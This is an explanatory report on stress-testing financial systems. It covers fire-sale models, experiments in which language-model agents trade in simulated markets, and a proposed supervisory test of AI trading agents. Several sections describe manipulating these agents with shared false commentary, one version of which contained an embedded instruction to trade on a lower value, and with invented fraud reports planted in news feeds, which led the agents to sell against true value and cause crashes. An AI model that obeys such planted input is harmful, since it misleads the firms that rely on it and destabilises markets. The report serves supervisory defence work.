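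In sterling corporate bonds, pension schemes and LDI funds wanted to sell about £4 billion, more than anyone else. Many schemes had similar pre-agreed lists of what to sell first, and LDI managers authorised to sell for a scheme said they had very little discretion to depart from these lists. Banks were willing to buy and hold about £4 billion of these bonds, but five banks accounted for 85% of that. Roughly £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer. In the second round, the Bank assumed a further fall in price, and about £2 billion still had no buyer. Some investors were interested in buying at low prices, but they needed weeks or months to raise money and study the companies.

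The Bank found no self-reinforcing spiral, because lower corporate bond prices gave firms little additional need for cash. This usefully corrects models in which every price fall forces more sales. But the Bank ran only two rounds and chose the second price fall itself, so the exercise can't show the price at which the remaining £2 billion would have sold.

The gilt market coped by a narrow margin. Sales used up 70% of what banks would take on without charging more, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. The result also depended on the starting date. In October 2023 hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, but by November 2024 they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if the same shock happened then and banks cut this lending by 10%, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion of gilts, more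 than doubling the sales in the exercise. Because results can go out of date within a year, supervisors need a test they can repeat easily, and the Bank plans to do more of this work with its own models. It has also started a second exercise, on private markets, and AI is a possible subject for a later one.

### How far to trust the results

Price impact is probably the least reliable number in these models. In the two-firm example, lowering it from 0.05% to 0.03% per £1 million cuts the total fall from 9.5% to 4.6%. Cont and Schaanning found the same sensitivity in real data. When they varied market depth and the size of the shock, their results for the European banking system ranged from no fire sales to the failure of every bank. They rejected the square root model of price impact because it makes the speed of selling irrelevant, although it seems to fit ordinary orders better than the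 proportional model they used.

Uncertainty about price impact can affect the ranking of banks less than it affects total losses. In the model of Greenwood and colleagues, halving the price impact of every asset halves each bank's losses from other banks' sales, so the ranking of banks by those losses stays the same. But the ranking can change if the error in price impact is larger for some assets than for others.

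The other large assumption is how firms will behave. The evidence that banks keep to a target ratio comes from quarterly data, and Cont and Schaanning doubted that banks would defend such a target within days in a crisis, when selling is expensive. Asking firms directly helps, but the Bank's participants answered in a calm year, and the Bank acknowledged that they might be more cautious about buying in a real crisis. With enough adjustable assumptions, a modeller can reproduce almost any past crash, so matching one is weak evidence that a model will predict the next.

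There is good independent evidence for the fire-sale mechanism in these models, though not for the huge losses that some simulations produce. Falato, Hortacsu and colleagues (2021), in *Fire-Sale Spillovers in Debt Markets*, found that when withdrawals force a fund to sell, other funds that hold the same assets earn less and lose investors too, which leads to further sales. A one-standard-deviation rise in their measure of these spillovers lowered the other funds' returns by 0.45 percentage points.

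Greenwood and colleagues compared their estimates with the share prices of 49 listed banks from the end of 2009 to July 2011. Shares in banks that were one standard deviation more exposed to other banks' sales fell about 5 percentage points further. But the estimates explained only 9% of the differences between banks, and they used data published at the end of the period, so this was not a forecast. Duarte and Eisenbach showed that each bank's contribution to their index predicted other measures of systemic risk, which supports the index only to the extent that those measures are right.

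Even with an accurate model, a stress test will miss a danger if its scenario leaves out the shock that would expose it. In *Measuring systemic risk*, Schaanning and Cont used the overlaps between banks' holdings to find the scenario that would spread the most losses, and compared it with the scenario in the EU's 2016 stress test. The official scenario did not precisely target the weaknesses in the banks' portfolios. Supervisors with data on holdings can therefore search for the most damaging shock instead of guessing what the next crisis will be.

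## Simulated markets with language-model traders

The traders in the simulated E-mini market placed orders at random, and the banks in the fire-sale models followed a few fixed rules. Researchers have since used language models instead. Each model reads the latest price and places an order, the orders move the price, and every model reads the new price in the next round. Most of the experiments on herding and forecasting did not include this feedback.

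### Calm markets and bubbles

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had eight GPT-4o agents trade one stock through an order book. The stock's dividends made each share worth $28. When trading started at $14, the price climbed towards $28 within 15 rounds. When it started at $56, the price stayed far above $28. Two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic and nobody could sell short, which may explain much of the difference. More generally, the agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. The same model traded as a value investor under one prompt and as a trend-follower under another, so firms that use the same model can still trade differently if their prompts differ.

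In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a market game that regularly produces bubbles when people play it. Each share pays 0.7 units a round on average and cash earns 5%, so a share is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price was typically less than 1 unit away from 14. The average price across 19 human markets was typically about 21 units away. Henning and colleagues concluded that language-model markets don't behave like human ones and shouldn't stand in for them. They also ran three markets that mixed six models, and one produced a bubble.

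Newer work suggests that this bubble was not a one-off. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a game where six agents only forecast the next price. The current price is the average forecast plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts the asset's true value of 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 300, the price is 289, so a shared belief in a high price is nearly self-fulfilling. Four models produced a bubble in every run, one did so in 40% of runs, and ten never did. Among those ten, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models priced the asset at almost exactly 60.

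Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, yet a bubble formed in about half of 50 runs of this mixed market, sometimes after a long calm. Gemini 3 Flash, which always forecast 60 when trading with its own copies, began to follow the trend when it shared a market with five copies of the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B. It earned more than they did and made the bubbles shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously, and it slowed the bubbles down. Testing a model only against its own copies would therefore have missed how it behaves in a mixed market, and mixing models was not enough to make the market stable.

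In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran auctions with 20 to 24 agents and found that the agents expected recent price rises to continue. Prompts written to suppress such habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts written to strengthen them made bubbles larger.

All these games give agents the dividend and the interest rate, from which a good model can calculate the right price. Nobody can do that for a real company, so the simulated markets may have been calm more because the models could calculate the price than because they tend not to speculate.

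### Do more capable models act more alike?

Before running any simulated market, Ross and colleagues asked seven models how they would trade in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between the share's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and Ross and colleagues averaged the answers. They then subtracted each model's usual response to the gap between price and value, and calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

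Ross and colleagues found higher residual correlations between more capable models, whether they measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, or by a rating based on people's preferences between chatbots. Capability and whether the two models shared a provider together accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs with MMLU-Pro and 48% with the preference rating. The residual had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even a very large number of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

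The link between capability and correlation is only suggestive, because the 21 pairs overlap, with each model appearing in six of them. If one weak model answers erratically, six pairs will have both low capability and low correlation, which tilts the fitted line upwards. The usual significance tests treat the pairs as independent, so they overstate the strength of the evidence.

The finding that a shared provider makes no difference is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whichever seven took part, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

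The residual also removes only the response to mispricing. Suppose analysts favour a share and every model buys a little more of it. That extra buying stays in the residual and raises the correlation, even if the analysts are right. Capable models probably notice such cues more reliably, so part of the rise may reflect good reading of the same facts and not shared mistakes. (The orders would still arrive together.)

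Averaging five answers from each model also raises the correlation between models. If half the variance in a single answer is common to two models and the other half is random, the correlation is 0.5 between single answers and 0.83 between averages of five. A real agent normally places its first order, not the average of five.

Finally, higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more risk. The floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance, and better models might have smaller remainders, which would reduce the variance. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but the floor of 0.010 is for all the models together, so it doesn't show whether the floor rises with capability.

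### The same commentary for every trader

The market experiments tested the effect of replacing random traders with language models. A single share was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33, and $90 from round 66 until trading ended after 100 rounds. Each run used one of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The agents saw the price, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the share's value.

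The price stayed closer to that value as more language models took part. With no random traders left, the average error was about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. The error was smaller for models that traded harder on a given gap, and Sonnet, the most capable of the three, was the most cautious. But Ross and colleagues call the outcome mixed, because participation also amplified instability at its peak.

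They then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, all three models still beat the random traders. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. Suppose the share is worth $120 and trades at $100. An agent that believes the comments values it at $92 to $96, so it sells when it should buy.

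In a market made up entirely of such agents, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. With the generic comments, every order pushed the price towards true value. With the misleading comments, 68% of orders did so for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, below the 50% expected by chance.

The experiment shows convincingly that a shared false premise can turn useful traders into harmful ones. The exact multiple is less reliable, because Ross and colleagues ran each misleading-commentary condition with only three random seeds (the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events) and each ordinary condition with five. The misleading comments also contained an instruction, so the agents may have been obeying it as much as believing the false premise. Because every run used only one kind of language model, the experiment can't show whether mixing models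 would have helped.

### One false headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked how many agents it takes to cause a crash (Nitesh Saxena, not the Maxime Saxena of the bubble study). They measured how three models trade, then simulated hundreds of agents that acted with the measured probabilities. This takes much less computation than calling a language model for every order.

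In the first step, they wrote 108 market situations and gave each one three times to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. In every situation the agent held 300 shares. The situations combined nine recent price changes between −6% and +6%, three companies, a position that was either new or down 3%, and either no news or one unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

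DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the times it saw it. When the models sold, they nearly always sold everything. Without the report, the models behaved differently from each other. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when its position was at a loss and the price had just dropped 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if its position was at a loss.

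Wang and Saxena also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything on a fake press release from 2000 about the company Emulex. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases on a false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House that named Barack Obama, mostly because it recognised the hoax. It sold in 96% of cases when the tweet said "the President" instead. Replaying a famous hoax can therefore greatly understate how readily a model would sell on a new one.

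The simulated market trades one share, worth $100, for an hour. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004 at first, and by up to five times as much when the price becomes volatile. Against this, ordinary "value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Under steady selling, the price stops falling once they buy as fast as others sell:

$$\text{fall in dollars}\approx\frac{\text{shares sold per second}}{80}$$

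One of the three shocks is a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price falls 2.6% without any AI agents. A larger program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes and lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as in May 2010. The third shock, the false report, moves the price by only 0.1% by itself.

Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, at times staggered across agents. The interval comes from TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model agents discuss each trade. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision. They ran each setting 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5% as a crash.

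When the market held 100 DeepSeek agents, the false report rarely caused a crash (2% of runs), but the crash rate rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model they used. Two hundred agents hold only 60,000 shares, half as many as the smaller program sold. Spread evenly over four minutes, their sales would lower the price by about $3. But the sales arrive in blocks of 300 shares, some close together, and the resulting volatility makes each sale move the price further. When Wang and Saxena stopped volatility from increasing the price impact of sales, 200 agents never caused a crash.

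Agents could make a bad fall worse even without false news. When the larger program sold, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%. With 800 Gemini agents, the fall was 11.6%. Luna's agents, which ignored price changes, had no effect. Firms' choice of model therefore mattered a great deal for this shock but hardly at all for the headline.

The DeepSeek result is based on nine answers for each combination of price change, news and position. Resampling those answers mostly gave falls of 15.8% to 18.1%, so the result is fairly stable. The Gemini estimates are much less stable. With 800 agents, the estimated chance that the smaller program caused a crash ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which answers the resampling drew. To check the whole method, Wang and Saxena had Luna make live decisions after the false report, using prices that its own agents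 had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as in the simulation.

### Freezes, pauses and stop-losses

Wang and Saxena next tested safeguards that work without querying the language model. A *freeze* blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A *hard limit* caps each agent at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3%, leaving it with its remaining shares. A *second-source rule* lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it. They compared these with Limit Up-Limit Down, the circuit breaker that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

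| Safeguard | False report | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| *No AI agents* | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze removed nearly all the damage from every shock. The second-source rule removed only the damage from the headline, since the other two shocks contain no news to check. The rule also has to work almost perfectly. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs, because those 200 agents were enough to cause a crash.

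The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with the false report. The rule stops the price from moving more than 5% away from its average over the last five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. If the price slides steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average falls to $96.80 and the lower limit to $91.96, so the price drops 8% without reaching the limit. During the larger sell program, the pause started about twice per run but only partly contained the agents' selling.

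An ordinary stop-loss made matters far worse. It also acts at a 3% loss, but it sells the position instead of stopping the agent. With it, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs, because each group of sales pushed other agents past their own limits, as with the ten bond funds. Speed matters because, in the simulation, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by about $2.50, but selling them in one second would lower it by $48, even before volatility raised the impact. Nobody knows whether price impact stays proportional for sales that extreme, so the size of the price change is much less certain than its direction.

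The freeze also interrupted agents even when the market was calm, an average of 0.6 times an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour for 400 Gemini agents. A looser trigger reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 and still kept the falls close to those in a market without agents.

A more serious worry is that a freeze might keep prices from reflecting real news. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, but with the freeze and the hard limit, the price settled within 0.1% of that value.

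That result depends on the value traders, who know the correct price and never run out of money. When the agents are frozen, the value traders correct the price within minutes. In the crashes of 1987 and 2010, however, buyers ran short or withdrew. If AI agents did much of the buying, freezing all their orders would remove buyers too. The experiment therefore supports halts that bypass the model in a market where other investors can still absorb the selling, which probably describes most markets today.

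### How depth, speed and order size change the answer

| Study | What sets the price | AI agents | Pace | One order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira | Order book | 8 | 15 to 20 rounds | Agent's choice |
| Henning and colleagues | One auction per round | 20 or 24 | 30 rounds | Agent's choice |
| Saxena and colleagues | Average forecast | 6 | 50 rounds | None, only forecasts |
| Ross and colleagues | Net orders per trader | A varying share of traders | 100 rounds | Agent's choice |
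| Wang and Saxena | Net orders, offset by value traders | Up to 800 | One decision per 240 seconds | Usually all 300 shares |

The last two studies gave their agents different information, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether ordinary AI traders steady a market. Ross and colleagues told agents roughly what the share was worth, so the agents could correct its price. Wang and Saxena told agents only about recent prices, their own position and sometimes a headline. Such agents can react to a fall but have little basis for judging that it has gone too far. Agents in real markets would usually know something about value, though less than those in Ross and colleagues' study.

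The simulations also differ in how the number of agents affects trading. Ross and colleagues divide net orders by the number of traders, so doubling a group of identical traders leaves the price unchanged. Doubling the group in Wang and Saxena's market doubles the selling, and only this kind of simulation can reveal a tipping point in the number of agents.

That tipping point depends heavily on the set-up. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the false report caused a crash in about nine runs out of ten under the original settings. Doubling the number of value traders prevented the crashes, and so did having each agent split its sale into four orders. With 400 agents, the market still crashed in every run under both changes. The crash rate for 400 agents fell only when each agent had its own decision interval, between one and ten minutes. It was then 13%, compared with 97% for 600 agents.

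Faster decisions led to a larger price fall. The larger sell program lowered the price by 17.3% when DeepSeek agents decided every 240 seconds and by 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds, because the faster agents sold while the program was still selling. Four minutes is slow for software, and newer agents may well decide more quickly.

Giving agents five investor personalities, from long-term saver to day trader, had mixed effects. It cut the crash rate with 200 DeepSeek agents to 4%, because some of them did not sell after the headline. Luna's agents had done no harm with a single neutral prompt, but with the personalities some of them followed trends, so a group of 400 deepened the larger program's fall from 9.2% to 12.7%.

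Market depth matters most when applying these results to a real market. In the simulation, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which Wang and Saxena compare to a thinly traded stock. When they made the market ten times deeper, it took 2,000 to 3,000 agents to make a crash nearly certain, instead of 200 to 300. If that pattern continued, which nobody has tested, a crash in a market 100 times deeper than the original would take up to 30,000 agents, all holding the same stock and selling within a few minutes of one another.

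The number of agents is therefore a poor warning threshold for a supervisor. Three hundred of these agents hold $9 million of shares between them, and one agent at a modest fund could hold as much. It is more useful to compare the value of shares that would be put up for sale within a few minutes with the value that other investors would buy in that time. Even that comparison can change within a day. In the flash crash of 2010, a limit based on the morning's market depth would have been far too high by the afternoon.

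## How a stress test of AI agents could be built

Wang and Saxena chose the three models in their simulated market and wrote the prompts themselves. A supervisor needs the same kind of result for the agents that firms use, with those firms' holdings and loss limits. No central bank or regulator appears to have published such a test by early December 2026, though several are doing related work.

### What supervisors have done so far

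The most public argument has been in the UK. The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry and financial regulators, published its report on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). It accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see approach", as quoted in Vixio's *Lawmakers Warn UK’s AI Oversight in Financial Services is Too Passive*. The committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reported that neither was running AI-specific cyber or market tests at the time.

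Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She described scenario analysis of how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, which will feed into the Bank's wider stress testing. The Bank was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign partners on simulations of when trading agents might herd. Only the simulations concern agents acting together. A test of a slump in AI companies' shares wouldn't measure the risk from agents acting together, because such a slump could hurt even a bank that uses no AI. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", as Bruce reported for Reuters.

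The simulation work became public in June as *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Researchers will put language-model portfolio managers and rule-based ones in the same simulated market and compare how they allocate money, to learn what strengthens or weakens correlated decisions. According to a project poster, they will also examine amplification under stress, explore ways to shape the agents' behaviour, and produce a proof of concept and a report. Business Quarter still described the project as under way on 27 November, and no results have appeared.

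Logos should be useful for finding out which features of an agent cause herding. But its managers are built for the experiment, so a supervisor can't use it to find out what the agents at particular firms would do.

A full system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) on AI is further off. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, reported that AI was one option for the next exercise and that the Bank had made no decision. The Bank does have people to build the models. *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* reported that it was setting up a permanent team of about six to ten after the first SWES, and that the team would start with agent-based models.

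| Work | State in early December 2026 | Does it test AI agents together? |
|---|---|---|
| First SWES | Finished in 2024 | No |
| Private-markets SWES | Due to finish in 2027 | No, but the scenario includes a fall in AI valuations |
| Project Logos | Under way, no results | Yes, in a simulated market |
| SWES on AI | One option, no decision | Not yet designed |
| Financial Stability Board's 12 practices | Published in October 2026 | No, they are guidance for firms |

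Elsewhere there are mostly warnings. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported a November speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. He said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could react alike, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets. He also worried about agents that notice signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) includes a special feature on AI adoption, and the review's foreword warns of heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers.

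The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, has published advice for firms. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports 12 sound practices, which according to Business Quarter cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets expectations for firms and technology providers. A firm could follow all this advice and its agent could still sell at the same time as other firms' agents.

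The rest of this design is therefore a proposal, assembled from methods that have worked separately.

### Mapping the agents

The test starts with an inventory of the agents. For each one, the supervisor needs to know what the agent can do without approval, how much it could sell or lend in an hour, what it holds, and every rule that can force or block a trade. The inventory should also list the agent's model, the model's version and the news feeds the agent reads. It should include advisory models if the people they advise nearly always follow the advice.

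The supervisor can ask a handful of large firms first and add smaller ones later, because those large firms may account for much of the danger, as with the portfolio insurers of 1987.

The supervisor can identify some risks from the inventory alone. It can find common positions by comparing firms' holdings, and common triggers by listing the price at which each loss limit applies and adding up what firms would have to sell at each price. To find common views, it has to run the agents, because a list of suppliers doesn't show them.

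### Giving every agent the same shock

Each agent should face every scenario twice, once with its firm's real portfolio and once with a standard portfolio that is identical for every agent, as in the Basel Committee's hypothetical-portfolio exercises. The real portfolio shows how much the agent would sell today. If eight of ten agents sell a company's shares from the standard portfolio but only three of their firms own any, the market is fairly safe for now, but it may not be next year if more of the firms own the shares.

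The test should cover the whole system, including the firm's instructions, its data feeds and the ordinary code that checks orders. A model might recommend selling everything while the code around it caps the sale at a tenth. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that firms and academics who advise the Bank and the FCA wanted to test both the whole system and its parts, since models can be updated independently.

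Each agent also needs a control run of the same simulated hour without the shock. Otherwise, the supervisor would count sales that the agent would have made anyway.

### Separating randomness from disagreement

Suppose ten agents read a false report about a company, and half of all their answers are "sell". This could mean very different things for the market:

- If each agent sells at random half the time, the number of sellers will usually be close to five. Eight or more will sell together about 5% of the time.
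- If five agents always sell and the others never do, there will be exactly five sellers every time.
- If every agent sells when the report mentions "fraud" and none sells when it mentions "accounting errors", there will be either ten sellers or none.

Giving the agents the same report several times shows whether their responses differ because they act randomly or because they disagree. It can't reveal the dangerous case, in which all ten agents react to the same detail, because that detail never changes. So the test has to vary the wording, the company and the time of day, and repeat each version several times.

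Ross and colleagues used five repeats, which is enough to estimate an average but too few to rule out a rare response. If an agent never sells in five runs, its true chance of selling could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to 14% after 20 runs without a sale and to 5% after 60.

### Measuring residual correlation

A scenario's designer sets the asset's true value, so the supervisor can calculate residual correlation much as Ross and colleagues did. The calculation should use single orders, though, because averaging several runs makes agents look more alike.

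With 100 versions of a scenario, the estimated correlation between two agents has a standard error of about 0.1, so a true correlation of 0.1 is hard to tell from zero. The average correlation over all pairs is much more precise, with a standard error of only about 0.02 for 100 similar agents whose orders roughly follow a bell curve. The supervisor should therefore trust the group's average much more than a claim that two particular firms act alike.

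Mild and severe versions need separate estimates, because pooling them could hide a jump in correlation under stress.

### Why the timing of orders matters

A supervisor who records only how much each agent sells will miss whether the agents sell at the same time. In two groups of 12 agents, for example, every agent might sell £10 million of the same shares within an hour of a false report. Both groups would sell an average of £10 million per five minutes, but one agent sells in each five-minute interval in the staggered group, while all 12 sell in the first interval in the bunched group.

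Suppose other investors will buy £10 million every five minutes without any change in price, and each £20 million of unfilled sell orders keeps the price 1% lower. The staggered group never moves the price. The bunched group still has £110 million of unfilled orders after five minutes, so the price falls 5.5%. Suppose also that some funds present in both markets must sell £60 million in total if the price falls 5%.

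| Minutes after the report | Staggered group: total sales in the interval | Price below start | Bunched group: total sales in the interval | Price below start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £10m | 0% | £120m | 5.5% |
| 10 | £10m | 0% | £60m (loss limits) | 8.0% |
| 15 | £10m | 0% | £0 | 7.5% |
| 30 | £10m | 0% | £0 | 6.0% |
| 60 | £10m | 0% | £0 | 3.0% |

Without the loss limits, the bunched group's price would also be back at its starting point after an hour. A test that measured only hourly sales and closing prices would then show no difference between the groups.

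The result depends on the length of the interval, so the supervisor should report results for several lengths, perhaps one minute, five minutes, an hour and a day. Short intervals suit currencies and shares in large companies. For corporate bonds, a day may be short enough, because some buyers in the first SWES needed weeks to raise money. The supervisor also has to record how long each agent takes to act in live use, because an agent may respond faster or slower on a quiet test server than on a busy trading day.

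### From orders to prices and back

The agents' orders then go into a market model, which extends the fire-sale loop:

1. Release the shock to every agent at the same simulated moment.
2. Collect the agents' orders for the next five minutes, with their usual delays.
3. Add the orders of people and conventional algorithms, which the model has to estimate.
4. Calculate the new price.
5. Update each firm's losses, margin calls and loss limits, and add any forced sales.
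6. Send the new price to the agents and continue until the simulated hour ends.

The last step matters because an agent that doesn't sell after a 2% fall might sell once other agents' sales have deepened the fall to 8%. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* noted that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control groups of interacting agents, as well as individual ones.

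To find out how much difference the agents make, the supervisor has to run the scenario again without them. Removing them entirely also removes any purchases they would have made. Replacing them with rule-based managers, as Project Logos plans to do, shows whether AI is worse than the software it would replace. Replacing them with people would be more relevant for many funds, but the supervisor would have to assume how people would act. I expect honest testers to disagree about which baseline to use, so the results should include more than one.

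The amount of computing looks manageable. With 50 agents, four scenarios, 20 versions of each, ten repeats and 12 five-minute intervals, the test needs 480,000 decisions. If each takes four minutes, as with the TradingAgents system that Wang and Saxena timed, the test would run for 32,000 hours, or 32 hours if 1,000 agents run at once. Measuring each agent's responses once and simulating from those, as Wang and Saxena did, needs less computing. The supervisor could then run the live agents only in cases where the simulated market comes close to crashing.

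Because price impact is so uncertain, the supervisor should run every scenario at several levels of market depth, including one in which the usual buyers withdraw, and publish the range of results.

Further runs can help find the cause of a fall by changing one thing at a time, such as giving agents different news feeds or removing their loss limits. In the invented example of the ten bond funds, the price fell 11%, and the agents' sales and limits caused 8 percentage points of that fall. Removing the limits makes the fall 4 points smaller, and reducing the number of agents that decide to sell from ten to three makes it 6.8 points smaller. These reductions add up to more than 8 points because the limits only matter once enough agents have sold. The 8 points therefore can't be divided neatly between the two causes, but the runs still show which changes would help.

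### Four scenarios

| Scenario | What the agents receive | What is really true | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price shock | A 5% fall in ten minutes, with no news | Value unchanged in half the versions, 5% lower in the rest | One hour |
| False news | An unsourced report of fraud | Value unchanged | One hour |
| Faulty model update | Ordinary news, read by a model with a hidden error | Value unchanged | One day to three months |
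| Credit downturn | Rising unemployment and defaults, and a set of loan applications | Some borrowers are riskier, most are not | Four quarters |

The test should apply the price shock to one share and to many, because the high-frequency traders studied by Brogaard and colleagues steadied prices when one share fell but not when many did. It should also count agents that stop buying, since they will not appear in a count of sales. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's concern in November that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity.

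The designers have to invent the reports for the false-news scenario, since models may recognise famous hoaxes. In some versions, the report should later turn out to be true. Otherwise, an agent that ignored all news would get the best result, and a market full of such agents would be slow to react to real fraud. The scenario also covers Barr's worry about manipulated inputs if the designers place the same false report in a data feed that many firms buy.

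In the faulty update scenario, one supplier sends every customer a new version that, for example, reads a loss as a profit in certain company accounts, but nothing stops working as it would in an outage. Members of the AI Consortium distinguished contagion that unfolds within minutes of an outage from correlated errors that spread slowly and may only become apparent when someone compares firms. For example, an error might raise loan approvals by 3 percentage points at each of 25 lenders, where approvals normally vary by about 2 points from month to month. To one lender, this looks like an ordinary month. But if the lenders' normal variations are unrelated, their average varies by only 0.4 points, so a 3-point rise in the average stands out. The test should measure how many decisions the agents make before anyone notices the error.

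The test simulates the credit downturn one quarter at a time. All the lenders' agents assess the same invented applications, first in normal conditions and then in the downturn, and businesses that can't refinance may default in the next quarter. Suppose rising unemployment alone would cut approvals by 6 percentage points, each 1-point fall in approvals raises the default rate by 0.1 points, and each 0.1-point rise in the default rate cuts approvals by another 0.4 points. Approvals then fall by a total of $6/(1-0.4)=10$ points, of which a one-quarter test would capture only the first 6.

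A supervisor worried about bank runs could adapt the false-news scenario to agents that manage deposits, and measure how much money leaves a bank in an hour. The test might have to include customers' own agents as well as those of financial firms.

### What to measure

| Output | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Added price fall | Deepest fall with the agents, minus deepest fall in the baseline |
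| Peak share selling | Largest share of agents that sell in one interval |
| Sales compared with buyers | Largest sales in one interval, divided by what others would buy in that time |
| Effective number | From residual correlation, weighted by the agents' size |
| Fall in loan approvals | Approval rate in normal conditions minus the rate in the downturn |
| Refused by everyone | Share of applicants that every lender rejects, compared with chance |

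Weighting matters when agents differ in size. If agent $i$ controls a share $w_i$ of the money, and orders vary in proportion to size, the effective number becomes

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{r+(1-r)\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of ten agents controls half the money and the other nine split the rest equally, the sum of the squared shares is 0.28. Even with no correlation, the ten are equivalent to only 3.6 independent agents of equal size, and with a residual correlation of 0.5, the number falls to 1.6. A supervisor who counted ten firms and ten different models would badly overestimate the variety in this market.

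Besides the average of each output, the supervisor should report how often the fall added by agents exceeds a level that would cause real damage, such as 5 points, and the conditions under which it does. The average alone can hide severe runs. If agents add nothing to the fall in 95 runs and add 20 points in the other five, the average is only 1 point.

### Obstacles

Trading firms guard their strategies, and a supervisor that held copies of all of them would be an attractive target for thieves. An answer is to send the scenarios to the firms. Each firm runs its own agent on its own computers and returns only the orders and their times, and the supervisor calculates the next price and sends it back. This makes it easier to cheat, so inspectors would need to check that the agent in the test is the one that trades. Suppliers are harder. Members of the AI Consortium complained of limited transparency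 from third-party providers, and a firm can't disclose a model version that its supplier won't reveal. The supervisor would have to obtain it from the supplier directly. (Firms could also pool encrypted data without showing it to anyone, which is a safeguard in its own right.)

Models change often. If each agent gets an update about once a month, roughly a quarter of the agents change every week, and a yearly exercise would be out of date before publication. I think the best response is for each firm to rerun a short set of standard scenarios after every important change, using stored responses to represent the other agents in the market. If the results differ noticeably from earlier ones, a full exercise could follow. Firms should keep a working copy of each tested version because the supervisor will need it later to check the predictions.

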